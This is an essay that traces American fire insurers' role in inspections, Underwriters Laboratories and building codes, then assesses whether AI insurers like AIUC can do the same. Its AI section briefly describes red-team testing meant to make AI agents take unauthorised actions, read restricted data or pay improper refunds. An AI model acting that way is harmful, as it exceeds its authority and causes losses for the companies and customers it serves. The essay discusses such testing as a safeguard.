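# Fire insurers as writers of safety codes, and whether AI insurers can follow them

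## Fire insurance in America from 1752 to 1877

Under a fire insurance policy, a property owner pays a premium, and the insurer promises to pay for repairs or rebuilding if the property burns. Fire insurance is a kind of property insurance, which covers the policyholder's own buildings and goods. Liability insurance, which pays what a policyholder owes to other people it has harmed, hardly figures in this early history. Underwriting is the insurer's decision, before issuing a policy, about whether to take the risk, on what terms and at what price.

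American fire insurers have inspected buildings as part of underwriting since 1752. Between the 1890s and the 1910s they also paid for a testing laboratory and helped write the electrical, sprinkler and building codes that cities later made law. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which has written a standard for AI agents and ties insurance to it, has presented this history as a model for AI since 2025, as have others. But before the laboratory and the codes existed, insurers mostly dealt with danger by refusing to insure particular houses or charging more for them, and three city fires bankrupted 123 companies.

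### Building law and fire companies before 1752

Legislators wrote fire rules for buildings before insurers did. The Great Fire of 1666 destroyed 13,200 houses in London. The law of February 1667 required brick or stone for all new buildings there, according to the UK Parliament's *An Act for rebuilding the City of London*. Surveyors enforced the law, and British History Online lists its sections on party walls (the walls that adjoining houses share) and wall thickness. Two insurers, the Hand-in-Hand, founded in 1696, and the Sun Fire Office, founded in 1710, later sent their own surveyors to inspect buildings before insuring them.

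Underwriters could not work out from an inspection what to charge for a new hazard. London's sugar refineries were one such hazard. The Insurance Museum's *Industrial Revolution* describes three London insurers abandoning the sugar industry from the later 1730s. The Hand-in-Hand kept insuring refineries at low rates, and between 1751 and 1800 it paid over £14,000 on 22 of them, 17 of which burned to the ground. American insurers also responded to new hazards by withdrawing or charging too little.

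Philadelphia had a building law by 1721. Its second section, now 53 P.S. § 16663 in Pennsylvania's statutes, let city surveyors enter private land, set out the foundations of party walls and decide how thick the walls should be. In 1895 the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania reviewed this legislation and found that the state first set a minimum thickness, nine inches, in 1852.

Philadelphia also had volunteer firefighters. In February 1735 Benjamin Franklin, then a printer there, published an anonymous letter in his own newspaper that warned against carrying hot coals around the house and, as *In Case of Fire* recounts, urged the city to license chimney sweeps. In December 1736 he and his associates formed the Union Fire Company. Under its articles, each member had to keep two leather buckets and four large linen bags, or pay a five-shilling fine for each one missing. When a member's house was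 in danger, the others ran there, packed his goods into the bags and posted two men at the doors to keep thieves out. The company limited its membership to 25. By 1752 the city's fire companies had 225 members, seven engines and 1,055 buckets, according to Montgomery's *A History of the Insurance Company of North America* (1885), but homeowners still had no one to compensate them if their houses burned down.

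Charleston, South Carolina, had tried to fill that gap in 1735 with the Friendly Society, the first American fire insurer. It was a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, who shared its losses. A great fire in 1740 ruined it, though some histories put its end in 1741. In Commonplace's *Insurance in Colonial America* (2006), Eric Wertheimer rightly attributes the failure to inadequate reserves, but the deeper problem was that all the insured houses stood in one town. Insurance works when only a few policyholders suffer losses in a given year and everyone else's premiums cover them. Houses that stand close together can burn in the same fire, leaving too few unaffected policyholders to cover the losses. Insurers call this correlated loss, or accumulation risk.

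### How the Philadelphia Contributionship chose its houses

The Union Fire Company considered offering insurance too, but dropped the plan in 1751 because it had too few members to raise enough capital. Franklin and others took the idea to a larger group, and in the spring of 1752 they organized the Philadelphia Contributionship for the Insurance of Houses from Loss by Fire, a mutual modelled on London's Hand-in-Hand.

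The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Surveying the Present* draws on the company's minutes to describe how it insured a house. An applicant paid ten shillings in earnest money, and then one of two surveyors, Joseph Fox or Samuel Rhoads, visited the house. Both were directors of the company and among the city's best-known master carpenters, and they earned two shillings and sixpence per survey. The surveyor wrote down the dimensions, the number of storeys, the construction, the party walls' thickness and whether the roof had a trap door and railings, so that people could get up there to put out a chimney fire. At their next meeting the directors read the report and decided how much to insure and at what rate.

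Brick houses with nine-inch party walls and a door onto a railed roof got the best terms. Owners of wooden houses with plastered wooden partitions paid the most until 1769, when the company stopped insuring wooden buildings. Bakers, coopers and apothecaries also paid extra. Some safeguards became conditions for applying. From April 1768, the clerk had orders not to send a surveyor to any house outside the city until the owner had put up iron rails and made a trap door.

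These rules dealt partly with physical danger and partly with what insurers call moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else pays for the loss. A mutual has some protection against moral hazard because members' neighbours pay for their losses. Members paid a deposit for a seven-year policy and got it back if there had been no fires. There were none in the first year, but in 1753 a house on Water Street burned. The repairs cost £154, and the company took five shillings and threepence from every pound each member had deposited, or about 26%, according to *Insurance*, an online history of the company. Members therefore had good reason to care about each other's chimneys. In 1777, during the British occupation, the company paid a sweep to go round the houses where soldiers were living, since the soldiers had no stake in the buildings.

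The Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship* credits the company's refusal to insure wooden houses with making the brick row house dominant in the city. The company did have some power over owners. It was the only fire insurer in Philadelphia until 1784, according to the Library Company of Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship*, and it had about two thousand policies by 1781. But the encyclopedia gives no count of brick and wooden houses before and after 1769, and owners had other reasons to prefer brick and could also go without insurance.

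The nine-inch wall is a clearer case of an insurer asking for something roughly a century before the law required it. But the legislators of 1852 may not have taken the figure from insurers, since nine inches may simply have been the thickness that competent bricklayers used. In other cases the law influenced the insurer. The company refused to insure Mrs. Lydia Biddle because of a wooden bakehouse next to her home, and the bakehouse was already unlawful.

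### The dispute over trees

A dispute over shade trees showed the limits of the company's power. The Contributionship's members voted to stop insuring houses with trees in front of them, because trees could feed a fire and get in firefighters' way. The Philadelphia Contributionship's *Timeline* dates the vote to 1784, but the Historical Society of Pennsylvania's *Mutual Assurance Company (Green Tree) records* and Shea (2014), an article on the plaques that insurers fixed to houses, give 1781. The earlier date fits the other evidence better. In August 1784 the tree owners published a notice, which Montgomery reprints, saying that more than forty members had already asked the company to repeal the by-law and that it had refused. The 1784 vote was probably that refusal.

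The tree owners had a good argument. State law expressly permitted trees in the street, and the owners offered to pay a higher premium for the danger, as bakers and apothecaries already did. When the company still refused, they founded a rival, the Mutual Assurance Company, soon nicknamed the Green Tree, which insured houses with trees at an extra charge.

The new company, the Green Tree, had no fire losses in its first seven years, but this is only weak evidence that the ban was overcautious. The company issued 64 policies in its first year and only eleven new ones in 1787, and a business that small can go years without a fire by luck. The Contributionship eventually adopted its competitor's approach, replacing the ban with an extra deposit in 1810 and dropping the deposit in 1823.

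A condition of insurance is much weaker than a law. The Contributionship could refuse to insure a house with a tree in front of it, but it could not forbid the owner to plant one, and once a second insurer existed, the owner could buy insurance there instead. Such competition can correct a rule that is stricter than the danger warrants, as the rule on trees arguably was, but it can undermine a justified rule just as easily.

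A condition of insurance also binds only the policyholder, whose brick house can still burn because of an uninsured wooden one next door. Insurers knew this. A Virginia mutual's instructions to its surveyors, transcribed in the University of Mary Washington's *Mutual Assurance Society Search Instructions*, required them to record the wall and roof materials of any building within twenty feet. These records helped the company set a price, but they did not make the neighbouring buildings safer.

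In 1795 the Contributionship joined other insurers in petitioning the city of Philadelphia to ban wooden buildings in its crowded sections. The petition is an early case of American insurers asking for a public law instead of relying on their own contract terms. The company had stopped insuring wooden buildings 26 years earlier, and the petition suggests that this had not stopped people from building them. A city ordinance would have bound every owner in the area, including those without insurance.

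### Why competing companies charged too little

The Insurance Company of North America, founded in Philadelphia in 1792, was a different kind of insurer. It was a stock company, in which investors put up the capital, $600,000, and took the profits. It began insuring against fire in 1794 and covered merchandise and household contents as well as buildings. Stock companies spread after 1810, when many marine insurers looked for other business because embargo and war had taken away much of their own (Baranoff 2008, *Fire Insurance in the United States*). Most stock companies insured property in their own city, partly because many states taxed the premiums of outside companies.

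They had the same problem as Charleston, but more money. In 1835 a fire destroyed New York's business district, caused between $15 million and $26 million of damage, and bankrupted 23 of the 26 local fire insurers.

Surviving insurers and new ones hired local agents to sell policies in many cities, so that the buildings they insured were no longer all in one place. By 1860 national companies with networks of agents had largely replaced the purely local ones. But this expansion also put dozens of companies into competition in every town, in a business that was easy to enter, and that created a problem with prices.

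Suppose, for illustration, that the insured buildings in a city are worth $10 million. Ordinary fires destroy $50,000 of them a year, and once every forty years a great fire destroys $4 million, an average of another $100,000 a year. An insurer covering all of these buildings has to collect $150,000 a year, or 1.5% of their value, to break even on average. A company that charges 0.8% collects $80,000, makes a profit in 39 years out of forty, and takes customers from insurers that charge 1.5%. If it saved its entire $30,000 annual surplus for twenty years, it would have $600,000 to put toward a $4 million loss. Its shareholders can lose only what they put in, so the rest of the loss falls on the policyholders.

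Across the country, Baranoff explains, competition forced insurers to base premiums on short-term costs, and the rates did not cover the citywide fires that came once or twice in a generation. Customers could not easily tell a sound policy from a worthless one until a fire came. State regulators required insurers to hold a minimum amount of capital, $100,000 in New York from 1851, but this made little difference in a very large fire. The same competition probably discouraged insurers from demanding safer buildings, since an owner who disliked one insurer's conditions could go to another, much as the tree owners had.

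Insurers understood the danger and tried to fix it together. In 1866, 75 companies formed the National Board of Fire Underwriters, which set up local boards around the country to agree on uniform rates. But each member of such an agreement does best by quietly charging less while the others keep to it. By 1870 competition had returned and the members gave up on uniform rates.

The next year, on October 9 and 10, 1871, the Chicago fire burned over 2,000 acres and close to 18,000 buildings and left 100,000 people homeless. Of the roughly 200 fire insurers doing business in the city, 68 went bankrupt. Insured losses were between $90 million and $100 million, and policyholders recovered only about 40% of what insurers owed them, leaving roughly $54 million to $60 million unpaid. In November 1872, a fire destroyed Boston's mercantile district and caused more than $50 million in insured losses.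 It bankrupted another 32 insurers, and policyholders recovered about 70% of what they were owed.

About a third of the insurers in Chicago failed, compared with nearly nine in ten of the local companies in New York in 1835. The cities and the fires were too different for a strict comparison, but this is roughly what one would expect if spreading policies over many cities had helped, though not enough to make up for decades of premiums that were too low. Philadelphia's old mutuals had survived a fire in July 1850 that burned 354 buildings near the Delaware River. The Green Tree promptly paid $95,000 on 58 claims. It could do so because it had built up a surplus of more than $414,000 over six decades of cautious business. That fire was a much smaller disaster than Chicago's, where a reserve of that size would not have gone far.

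The two fires revived the National Board. By 1875 it had organized more than 1,000 local boards, with district and state boards above them and the National Board as the final authority on rates. This time the resistance came from the companies' own local agents, who had always set their own prices and did not want to take orders. The depression after the Panic of 1873 weakened the effort further, and the second attempt collapsed as the first had.

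In 1877 the National Board's members voted to dismantle the central rating system and leave prices to local boards of agents, whose agreements held much better in the following decade. The National Board turned to promoting fire prevention and collecting statistics, which did not require any company to charge more than its rivals.

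## How insurers came to fund a laboratory and write codes

Local boards of agents kept to their price agreements after 1877 mainly because the agents had come to depend on each other. A company rarely insured one property for more than $10,000. Baranoff explains that twenty or more companies might therefore each insure $1,000 or $2,000 of a single commercial building. An agent who undercut the others on one building could lose a share of the insurance on the next.

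Some of these boards introduced schedule rating, in which an inspector started from a basic rate for the type of building, added a charge for each listed defect and subtracted a credit for each listed safeguard. For example, a warehouse insured for $20,000 might have a basic rate of 1%, or $200 a year (all the numbers in this example are invented). If the openings in its inside walls have no fire doors, the schedule adds 0.2%, or $40 a year, so doors that cost $150 would pay for themselves in just under four years. But if twenty companies each insured $1,000 of the warehouse and only one offered the reduction, the owner would save $2 a year and probably wouldn't install the doors.

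A schedule like this works only if the inspector knows which doors will stop a fire. Until then, agents had mostly relied on their own experience of local buildings, which was little help with electric wiring because it was new to everyone.

### From a furnace test to a city ordinance

Fire doors show how the system worked once it was complete, by about 1916. An unprotected opening lets a fire spread from one part of a warehouse to the next. Engineers at Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a Chicago testing laboratory that fire insurers paid to set up, heated doors in a furnace until they glowed and then turned a fire hose on them. In 1903 UL published its first standard, a technical specification for tin-clad doors (wooden doors covered in metal). It is still in force, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023).

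A manufacturer could then submit a door for testing, and UL listed the products that met its standards in published lists. A rating inspector who visited a warehouse could check for a listed door and add a charge if there was none. A city could also require listed doors by law. Cities often started from a model code, a full set of rules that an organisation offers for adoption, and a city's version became an ordinance when the council passed it. The U.S. Department of Housing and Urban Development's *Evolution of Building Regulations in the United States* (1981) explains that the code requires a building to have sprinklers, for example, while the standard gives the details of how to install them.

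Only the ordinance reached owners who had no insurance, as the Philadelphia petitioners of 1795 had wanted.

### William Merrill's laboratory

William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, worked as an inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters. According to *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), a history that UL sponsored, he suggested a testing laboratory to the board, which turned him down. In 1893 he went to Chicago, where local insurers wanted someone to inspect the electrical installations at the World's Fair. He set up a laboratory on the third floor of a fire patrol station, with about $350 of equipment, one helper and a clerk. Two insurers' associations, one for Chicago and one for the Midwest, provided the money.

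Merrill signed his first test report on March 24, 1894. It covered an asbestos paper that the manufacturer claimed was fireproof and did not absorb water. Merrill found that the paper did not burn but did absorb water, so it was no good as electrical insulation. UL's own history, *Engineering Progress* (2019), acknowledges that UL's early work helped make asbestos popular in houses and schools, and that asbestos later proved deadly to people who inhaled it. It also says that asbestos saved many lives in fires, but gives no estimate. Merrill tested for fire, the danger his funders insured against, and they did not pay claims for lung disease.

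The laboratory's second field was acetylene, a gas used for lighting. Early acetylene generators tended to explode, and insurers in Chicago, Boston and Atlanta began separate studies of them. When their reports conflicted, the National Board moved the testing to Chicago. The Board was already contributing to Merrill's electrical work, which in 1895 came to 75 tests on a budget of $3,000. In November 1901 the laboratory became a corporation called Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc., and in 1903 the National Board paid for a site and a fireproof building.

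Merrill soon found that manufacturers were selling products worse than the samples he had tested. UL responded with unannounced factory inspections, and in 1906 it started a label service, which marked individual products that matched the approved sample. In a 1914 speech, which Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 91* (2012) reprints, Merrill said that inspectors were working at about 1,000 factories and that manufacturers had used 40 million labels the year before. By then, sixty per cent of UL's work took place outside its laboratories.

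The label also affected what buyers would pay. Brearley writes that electrical dealers at a 1922 auction in Brooklyn bid ten dollars a hundred for some receptacles after the auctioneer assured them that the goods were approved. When the buyer found that UL had not listed them, the auctioneer had to sell them again, and the best offer was four dollars. The story comes from a promotional book, but dealers plausibly cared about the label because many insurers and city inspectors looked for it.

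Household buyers often cared less. Electric irons came onto the market in 1912 and became very popular, although early models frequently started fires. UL did not list one until 1926, when a manufacturer submitted an iron with automatic temperature control, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.*, a company history. Until then, people bought irons that had failed UL's tests or had never been through them.

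### How manufacturers came to pay for the testing

The insurers' money went mainly into buildings and equipment. In a May 1912 address, reprinted in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (2011), the National Board's president told its members that they had paid for UL's buildings and plant without receiving rent or dividends. He said manufacturers were already paying the operating costs of testing their products. UL dates its financial separation from the National Board to 1917, whereas Wernick says UL was supporting itself on fees from 1916. Manufacturers had largely taken over the running costs some years before either date.

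Lawsuits were one reason for the break. In December 1911 the Gutta Percha and Rubber Manufacturing Company, which made fire hose, served a summons on the National Board, accusing it of damaging the company's business and of being a monopoly in restraint of trade. A National Board official later wrote to Merrill that the board needed to stay out of such disputes, and mentioned the hose suit. Merrill wanted UL to be independent too, because some outsiders thought it served the board's agenda.

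Insurers stopped paying for UL but kept control of it. The United States Board of Tax Appeals' *Underwriters' Laboratories, Inc. v. Commissioner* (1942) describes the arrangement, because UL had claimed a tax exemption and the tax board had to decide who benefited from its work. The National Board had contributed about $300,000 in all, but nearly all of UL's income came from manufacturers, who paid it $1.8 million in 1937. Yet thirteen of UL's fifteen trustees were officers of fire insurance companies, and the National Board had 198 votes, one for each of its member companies. The tax board denied the exemption, partly because insurers were getting the research "without cost". UL won its non-profit status in a 1954 decision.

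This arrangement limited but did not remove the conflict of interest in having manufacturers pay for their own tests. Manufacturers paid whether the product passed or failed, and around 1916 about half of the products failed. But UL also sold labels and factory inspections, which it could sell only for products that had passed. The main protection against leniency was probably the insurers' control of the board, since insurers would have to pay for fires that a bad product caused.

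UL is now three organisations. UL Research Institutes (*Our History*) does research, and UL Standards & Engagement publishes more than 1,700 standards and related documents. UL LLC took over the testing and certification business, according to doc.surf's *UL (safety organization)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. The federal workplace safety agency recognises several laboratories besides UL LLC, so manufacturers can use another one.

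### Who wrote the sprinkler, electrical and building rules

Sprinklers presented a different problem from doors or wire, because a good sprinkler head is of little use if the pipes feeding it are too small. Insurers therefore also had to agree on how to install a system. According to the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), nine sprinkler standards were in use within 100 miles of Boston in the mid-1890s. Insurers founded the NFPA in 1896 to settle on one. Its original members were all insurance underwriting firms, according to the trade association PEI. Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 209* (2013) reproduces a 1900 letter in which the National Board resolved to adopt the NFPA's standards and pay for printing them.

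The NFPA admitted people and organisations from outside insurance in 1904, according to Fire & Safety Journal Americas' *Growth, challenges, and milestones*. Some of its early work also relied on the government. During the Baltimore fire that year, fire engines from nearby towns could not connect their hoses to the city's hydrants because the threads did not match. NIST's *History* says the federal standards agency surveyed hose threads across the country, and the NFPA based its 1905 standard for couplings on the data.

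Insurers wrote the electrical code with other groups from the start. The title page of the 1897 edition of the National Board of Fire Underwriters' *National Electrical Code* calls it the National Board's rules, but the next page describes it as the joint work of "Electrical, Insurance, Architectural and allied interests" and names nine associations. Three represented insurers, and the others represented architects, electrical engineers, mechanical engineers, street railways, electric light companies and fire engineers. Their delegates had voted unanimously to recommend the code to their associations.

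The electrical industry wanted a common code because each insurance company had been writing its own wiring rules, and installers had to cope with the differences. The 1897 code gave them one set of instructions. It required them, for example, to solder every joint and to run any wire that passed through a wall in a tube of glass, porcelain or a similar material. The inspection department in charge could allow some exceptions in writing. The NFPA took over the code around 1911. By the 1978 edition, 51 organisations were taking part, and no interest group could hold more than a third of the seats on any panel.

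The National Board wrote its model building code itself. It had set up a committee on fire laws after the Boston fire of 1872, but did not publish the code until 1905, after the Baltimore fire. The code was the country's first model building code, and a National Board engineer pointed out in a 1952 talk, included in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 118* (2013), that cities could use it without paying or asking permission.

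Few cities adopted the National Board's building code at first. At the NFPA's 1918 meeting, Ira Woolson, another engineer at the National Board, guessed that "about eight or nine" had done so (transcript in Schulte's *Fire Protection History-Part 187*, 2013). He said a city usually needed at least two years to pass a building code, and sometimes three times as long, because somebody always disliked something in it. He also said that the codes cities were drafting had improved by 75% in ten years and that forty schools were teaching the National Board's version. Woolson was estimating his own employer's influence, though he gave some of the credit to other good codes. The National Board's code probably affected many more cities through copying and teaching than through formal adoption.

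The National Board could influence city governments more strongly by grading their fire defences. It began evaluating them in 1889 and published a grading schedule in 1916. Its inspectors visited every town with more than 25,000 people and scored the water supply, fire department, alarm system and building laws. A better score meant lower premiums in that town, so fire chiefs could cite the schedule when they asked for new engines or bigger water mains. According to the Department of Housing and Urban Development, nobody tried to find out whether the savings on premiums and fire losses covered the cost of these improvements.

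### Why insurers had to share the cost

An insurer with a share *s* of the market pays roughly that share of the industry's fire losses. If research reduces those losses by *S* a year, the insurer gains at most *sS*. It will therefore pay the whole cost of the research, *C*, only if *sS* is greater than *C*, so its market share must be greater than *C*/*S*.

Suppose that a laboratory costs $50,000 a year and prevents $1 million of insured losses (again, these numbers are invented). An insurer that pays for it alone needs more than 5% of the market to come out ahead. One with 3% would avoid $30,000 of losses but spend $50,000, so it would not build the laboratory, even though the industry as a whole would gain $950,000. If every insurer contributes in proportion to its market share, the same company pays $1,500 and still avoids $30,000 of losses.

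The gain is at most *sS* because competition or regulation can force insurers to pass the savings on to policyholders. The Board of Tax Appeals found that UL's work had reduced fire insurance rates, though it assumed that insurers made up for the lower rates by selling more policies.

Even when companies share the cost, each is tempted to let the others pay. In the example, a company that stops contributing while the rest continue keeps the full $30,000 and saves its $1,500. In his introduction to Brearley (1916), *Fifty Years of a Civilizing Force*, the National Board's general manager admitted that members who helped themselves through its work "also help their competitors". But a company can't hide unpaid dues as easily as it can hide price cuts, which many had made secretly after 1866. The sums were also small. The National Board's entire $300,000 investment in UL comes to about $1,500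 for each of the 198 companies that belonged in the late 1930s. Once manufacturers' fees covered the operating costs, insurers had hardly any costs left to share.

The formula may also explain why Boston's insurers turned Merrill down, since companies everywhere would have used results that Boston had paid for. Brearley does not give their reasons, though. Chicago's insurers did pay, but they had a World's Fair full of new wiring to inspect, and the laboratory cost them very little.

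One group of insurers had found a way to profit from prevention without the rest of the industry taking part. In 1835 New England textile mill owners founded the Manufacturers Mutual Fire Insurance Company because stock companies would not charge them less for better fire protection. It accepted only mills that met strict standards and allowed regular inspections. Because it was a mutual, the mill owners kept the savings when losses fell. It grew into the Factory Mutual System, whose engineers did their own research and product testing. But it could turn away a badly protected mill, whereas ordinary city insurers also faced the risk of fire from neighboring buildings.

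### Price agreements and antitrust law

Insurers can share a laboratory without agreeing on prices. Charging extra for a missing fire door is harder without such an agreement, because a rival can win the customer by dropping the charge. The local boards' price agreements therefore made schedule rating effective, but also made insurance more expensive.

Many policyholders noticed mainly the second effect. Federal antitrust law did not protect them, because the Supreme Court had held in *Paul v. Virginia* that insurance was not interstate commerce, so they turned to the states. Ohio passed the first law against insurers' price agreements in 1885. Nineteen states had such laws by 1906, but Baranoff finds that the laws had little effect. Where a state banned open agreements, insurers set up private rating bureaus that published "advisory" rates.

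After the Baltimore fire of 1904 and the San Francisco fire of 1906, states began to supervise joint rates instead of forbidding them. In 1910 New York's Merritt Committee started investigating fire insurance. Legislators hoped to uncover abuses like those an earlier inquiry had found in life insurance, but the committee found that most fire insurers made only modest profits. It concluded that cooperation among insurers was often in the public interest and recommended that the boards keep setting rates. A 1911 law let them do so under state review, as long as they charged the same rate for the same type of property.

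The New York law also required insurers to report their premiums and losses in a uniform way. Every major company did business in New York, so in 1914 the National Board set up an Actuarial Bureau to collect the figures nationally. Largely because of the state's requirement, insurers could now base their prices on much better data.

This lasted until 1944, when the Supreme Court decided a federal case against the South-Eastern Underwriters Association, which set rates in several southern states. The court reversed its earlier view and applied the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, to insurance. Within a year Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act, which left regulation to the states and gave insurers a limited exemption from antitrust law. Fire insurers had built UL, the codes and the grading system during decades when federal antitrust law did not apply to them and the states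 increasingly let them set prices together.

### Whether the codes reduced fire losses

By the early twentieth century, insurers were much better at paying claims from great fires. They paid about 90% of the $55 million in claims from Baltimore. After San Francisco, where the fire destroyed at least 25,000 buildings, they paid $225 million, again around 90% of what they owed. Chicago's policyholders had recovered about 40% in 1871. Baranoff attributes the improvement to the higher and steadier prices that the local boards maintained, which seems right, although companies had also spread their policies more widely by then. This is good evidence that the price agreements kept insurers solvent, but not that the codes prevented fires, since both cities burned.

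The end of citywide fires is better evidence for prevention, but it is hard to say who deserves the credit. The Department of Housing and Urban Development says that the grading schedule achieved its goal of eliminating these fires. Baranoff credits better construction and firefighting, without dividing the credit between insurers and cities. Cities had been improving their defences long before the National Board graded them. New York, for example, installed a pressurised water system for firefighting in 1842. The grading schedule worked by persuading cities to spend their own money on engines and mains, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the cities' own efforts. Neither history tries to separate the two by comparing fire losses per dollar of property in cities that responded to a bad grade with losses in similar cities that did not.

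Ordinary fires continued. At the National Board's annual meeting in 1922, members were dismayed that the country's fire losses were still so high after so much work on prevention (UL, 2019). Annual losses had grown from $43 million in 1865 to about $219 million in 1916, based on Brearley's figure of $600,000 a day. Much of this growth must have come from there being more to burn, since the value of insured property alone rose from about $12 billion in 1889 to $60 billion in 1916. Rising total losses therefore don't prove that prevention failed. They are also compatible with the end of citywide fires, because brick walls, fire doors and good water mains can keep a fire from crossing the street but don't stop an electric iron from starting one.

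## The case that insurers can do the same for AI

In July 2025 Rune Kvist, Rajiv Dattani and Brandon Wang published *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an essay arguing that insurers could make AI safer much as fire insurers had made buildings and wiring safer. The same month they launched AIUC to try this, with $15 million from investors including a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). Kvist had been a product lead at Anthropic, and Dattani an insurance partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. AIUC focuses on AI agents, which carry out plain-language instructions with little supervision, for example by paying refunds or changing software.

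The founders call their mechanism the "Incentive Flywheel". An insurer that has to pay when an AI agent fails will insist that the agent meet a standard, and auditors check whether it does. The insurer then charges safer companies less, which gives the others a reason to catch up. UL's standards, the rating inspectors and the schedule of charges played roughly the same roles for fire doors.

Anyone can write a standard and sell audits, so the argument depends on insurers having a reason to judge more honestly than other auditors. The founders contrast insurers with bond-rating agencies. Before the 2007–08 financial crisis, bond issuers paid these agencies for their ratings, and an agency that rated a bad bond too highly kept its fee. An insurer that misjudges a dangerous AI agent has to pay the claims. UL's history partly supports this, since insurers kept control of its board after manufacturers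 began paying for the tests. But many of the companies that insured Chicago in 1871 charged too little, even though their own money was at stake.

The founders don't expect the market to be enough on its own, so they ask governments to make insurance compulsory and to provide backstops, which are promises to cover losses too large for private insurers. Compulsory insurance would reach companies that would otherwise go without, but a company could still look for the least demanding insurer, as Philadelphia's tree owners did.

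Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, add that regulators will struggle to keep up with AI and that markets adapt faster. Their best recent example concerns copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover customers whose use of its Copilot tools led to copyright claims, and within months OpenAI, Adobe and others made similar promises. Smaller vendors bought insurance to offer something comparable, and had to adopt the safeguards their insurers required. This is decent evidence that business customers want someone to take responsibility if an AI product causes them losses, but weaker evidence about safety, because the op-ed has no figures on whether the tools infringed copyright less often afterwards.

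### The Franklin story

The 2025 essay wrongly credits the Philadelphia Contributionship with being America's first fire insurer and with starting the country's volunteer fire companies. Charleston's Friendly Society was founded 17 years before the Contributionship, and Franklin's Union Fire Company 16 years before it. The op-ed drops the claim about fire companies and calls the Contributionship the first fire insurance mutual, but the Friendly Society was also a mutual.

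The dates hardly matter to the flywheel argument, which depends only on the Contributionship having inspected houses, charged more for dangerous ones and refused to insure some. Leaving out Charleston matters more, because the first American fire insurer failed there when one fire hit too many of its policyholders. AI insurers face a similar danger if thousands of their customers depend on the same model.

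Trout, Dattani and Kvist conclude in the op-ed that Franklin solved Philadelphia's fire crisis "not through regulation but through market incentives", which is harder to defend. The city had a building law three decades before it had an insurer. In 1795, long after the Contributionship had stopped insuring wooden buildings, it asked the city to ban them from crowded areas. The accurate history fits the founders' policy requests better than their own version does, because it shows an insurer learning that it needed a law.

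### What AIUC-1 requires

AIUC-1 covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to Cabahu's *axigetik*, a commercial listing for help with certification, the standard has 51 requirements, with 65 mandatory controls and 65 optional ones. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the totals may change.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board (an international body of financial authorities), considers the risk that an agent pays a refund it shouldn't. Under AIUC-1, the agent's owner has to show that the agent can use only approved payment tools, that its transactions have limits, and that the system records every tool it uses. The owner can also require a person to approve sensitive payments. A tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and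 make decisions outside its job. These tests serve the same purpose as the ones UL's engineers ran with a furnace and a fire hose.

AIUC accredits the audit firms, and a company that wants certification chooses one. The auditor reviews evidence, and AIUC handles the technical testing. According to Sensiba, a provisionally accredited firm that sells these audits, the auditor must examine the agent's production code, configuration and logs. The agent must also be tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, which are designed to make it misbehave. Auditors review operational controls again each year, and the technical tests are repeated at least quarterly.

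Rival standards require less of this. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, has no specific control for hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact). AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards, such as filters that check whether the source material supports an answer, and an agent must reach set scores to pass.

AIUC makes certification a condition of its insurance. In February 2026 it announced a policy for ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents. The policy covers data leaks and financial losses from hallucinations, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). AIUC calls the policy the world's first, but that is true only for a narrow category, because the reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for underperforming AI models since 2018.

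Cover goes up to $50 million per customer. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* quotes AIUC's statement that "the world's most trusted insurers" back its policies, but doesn't name them. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with Dattani and the audit firm Schellman, links the cover to Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks. ConductAtlas (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, was listing AIUC-1 among its certifications by late August 2026. Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026) reported in September that AIUC had raised $40 million.

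This arrangement somewhat weakens the comparison with rating agencies. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors and runs the tests, but other insurers back the policies. AIUC's own losses from a lenient certificate would depend on its contracts with those insurers. They have a stronger reason than AIUC to check that AIUC-1 is strict enough, as the National Board's members did with UL.

The most useful evidence would compare losses at certified companies with losses at similar uncertified companies. AIUC announced the ElevenLabs policy only in February 2026, so there has been little time to collect such evidence.

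### Prices from tests instead of past losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a much fuller case. Of its 37 authors, four work for AIUC according to the title page, though a disclosure note in the report gives the number as three. Five work for the insurers QBE and Generali, and five for the insurance brokers Aon and Tysers. Others come from universities, research institutes, Anthropic and OpenAI. Only Trout, the lead author, necessarily endorses every claim.

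They point out that insurers normally set prices from past claims, and that AI is changing too quickly for this. The length of the tasks that agents can complete without help has been doubling about every four months, so a claim from two years ago may be little help in pricing cover for the agents now in use. They propose testing the agent itself. In performance evaluations, testers give the agent the kind of work it will do in practice and estimate how often it fails. In red teaming, they attack it on purpose to find out how much damage a failure could do. The insurer also measures how heavily the customer uses the agent, because a company's revenue is a poor guide to that.

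They combine these in a formula, which they present as schematic:

$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

Suppose a bank's AI agent handles 2 million customer conversations a year (all numbers here are invented). Tests suggest that it makes a costly mistake in one in 100,000 conversations, and that the average mistake costs $5,000. The bank can expect 20 mistakes a year, costing $100,000. The insurer multiplies this by 1 for an ordinary system design, by 1.2 because banking is a risky sector, and by 1.25 for accumulation risk. That gives $150,000, and dividing by 0.8 for a 20% profit margin gives a premium of $187,500.

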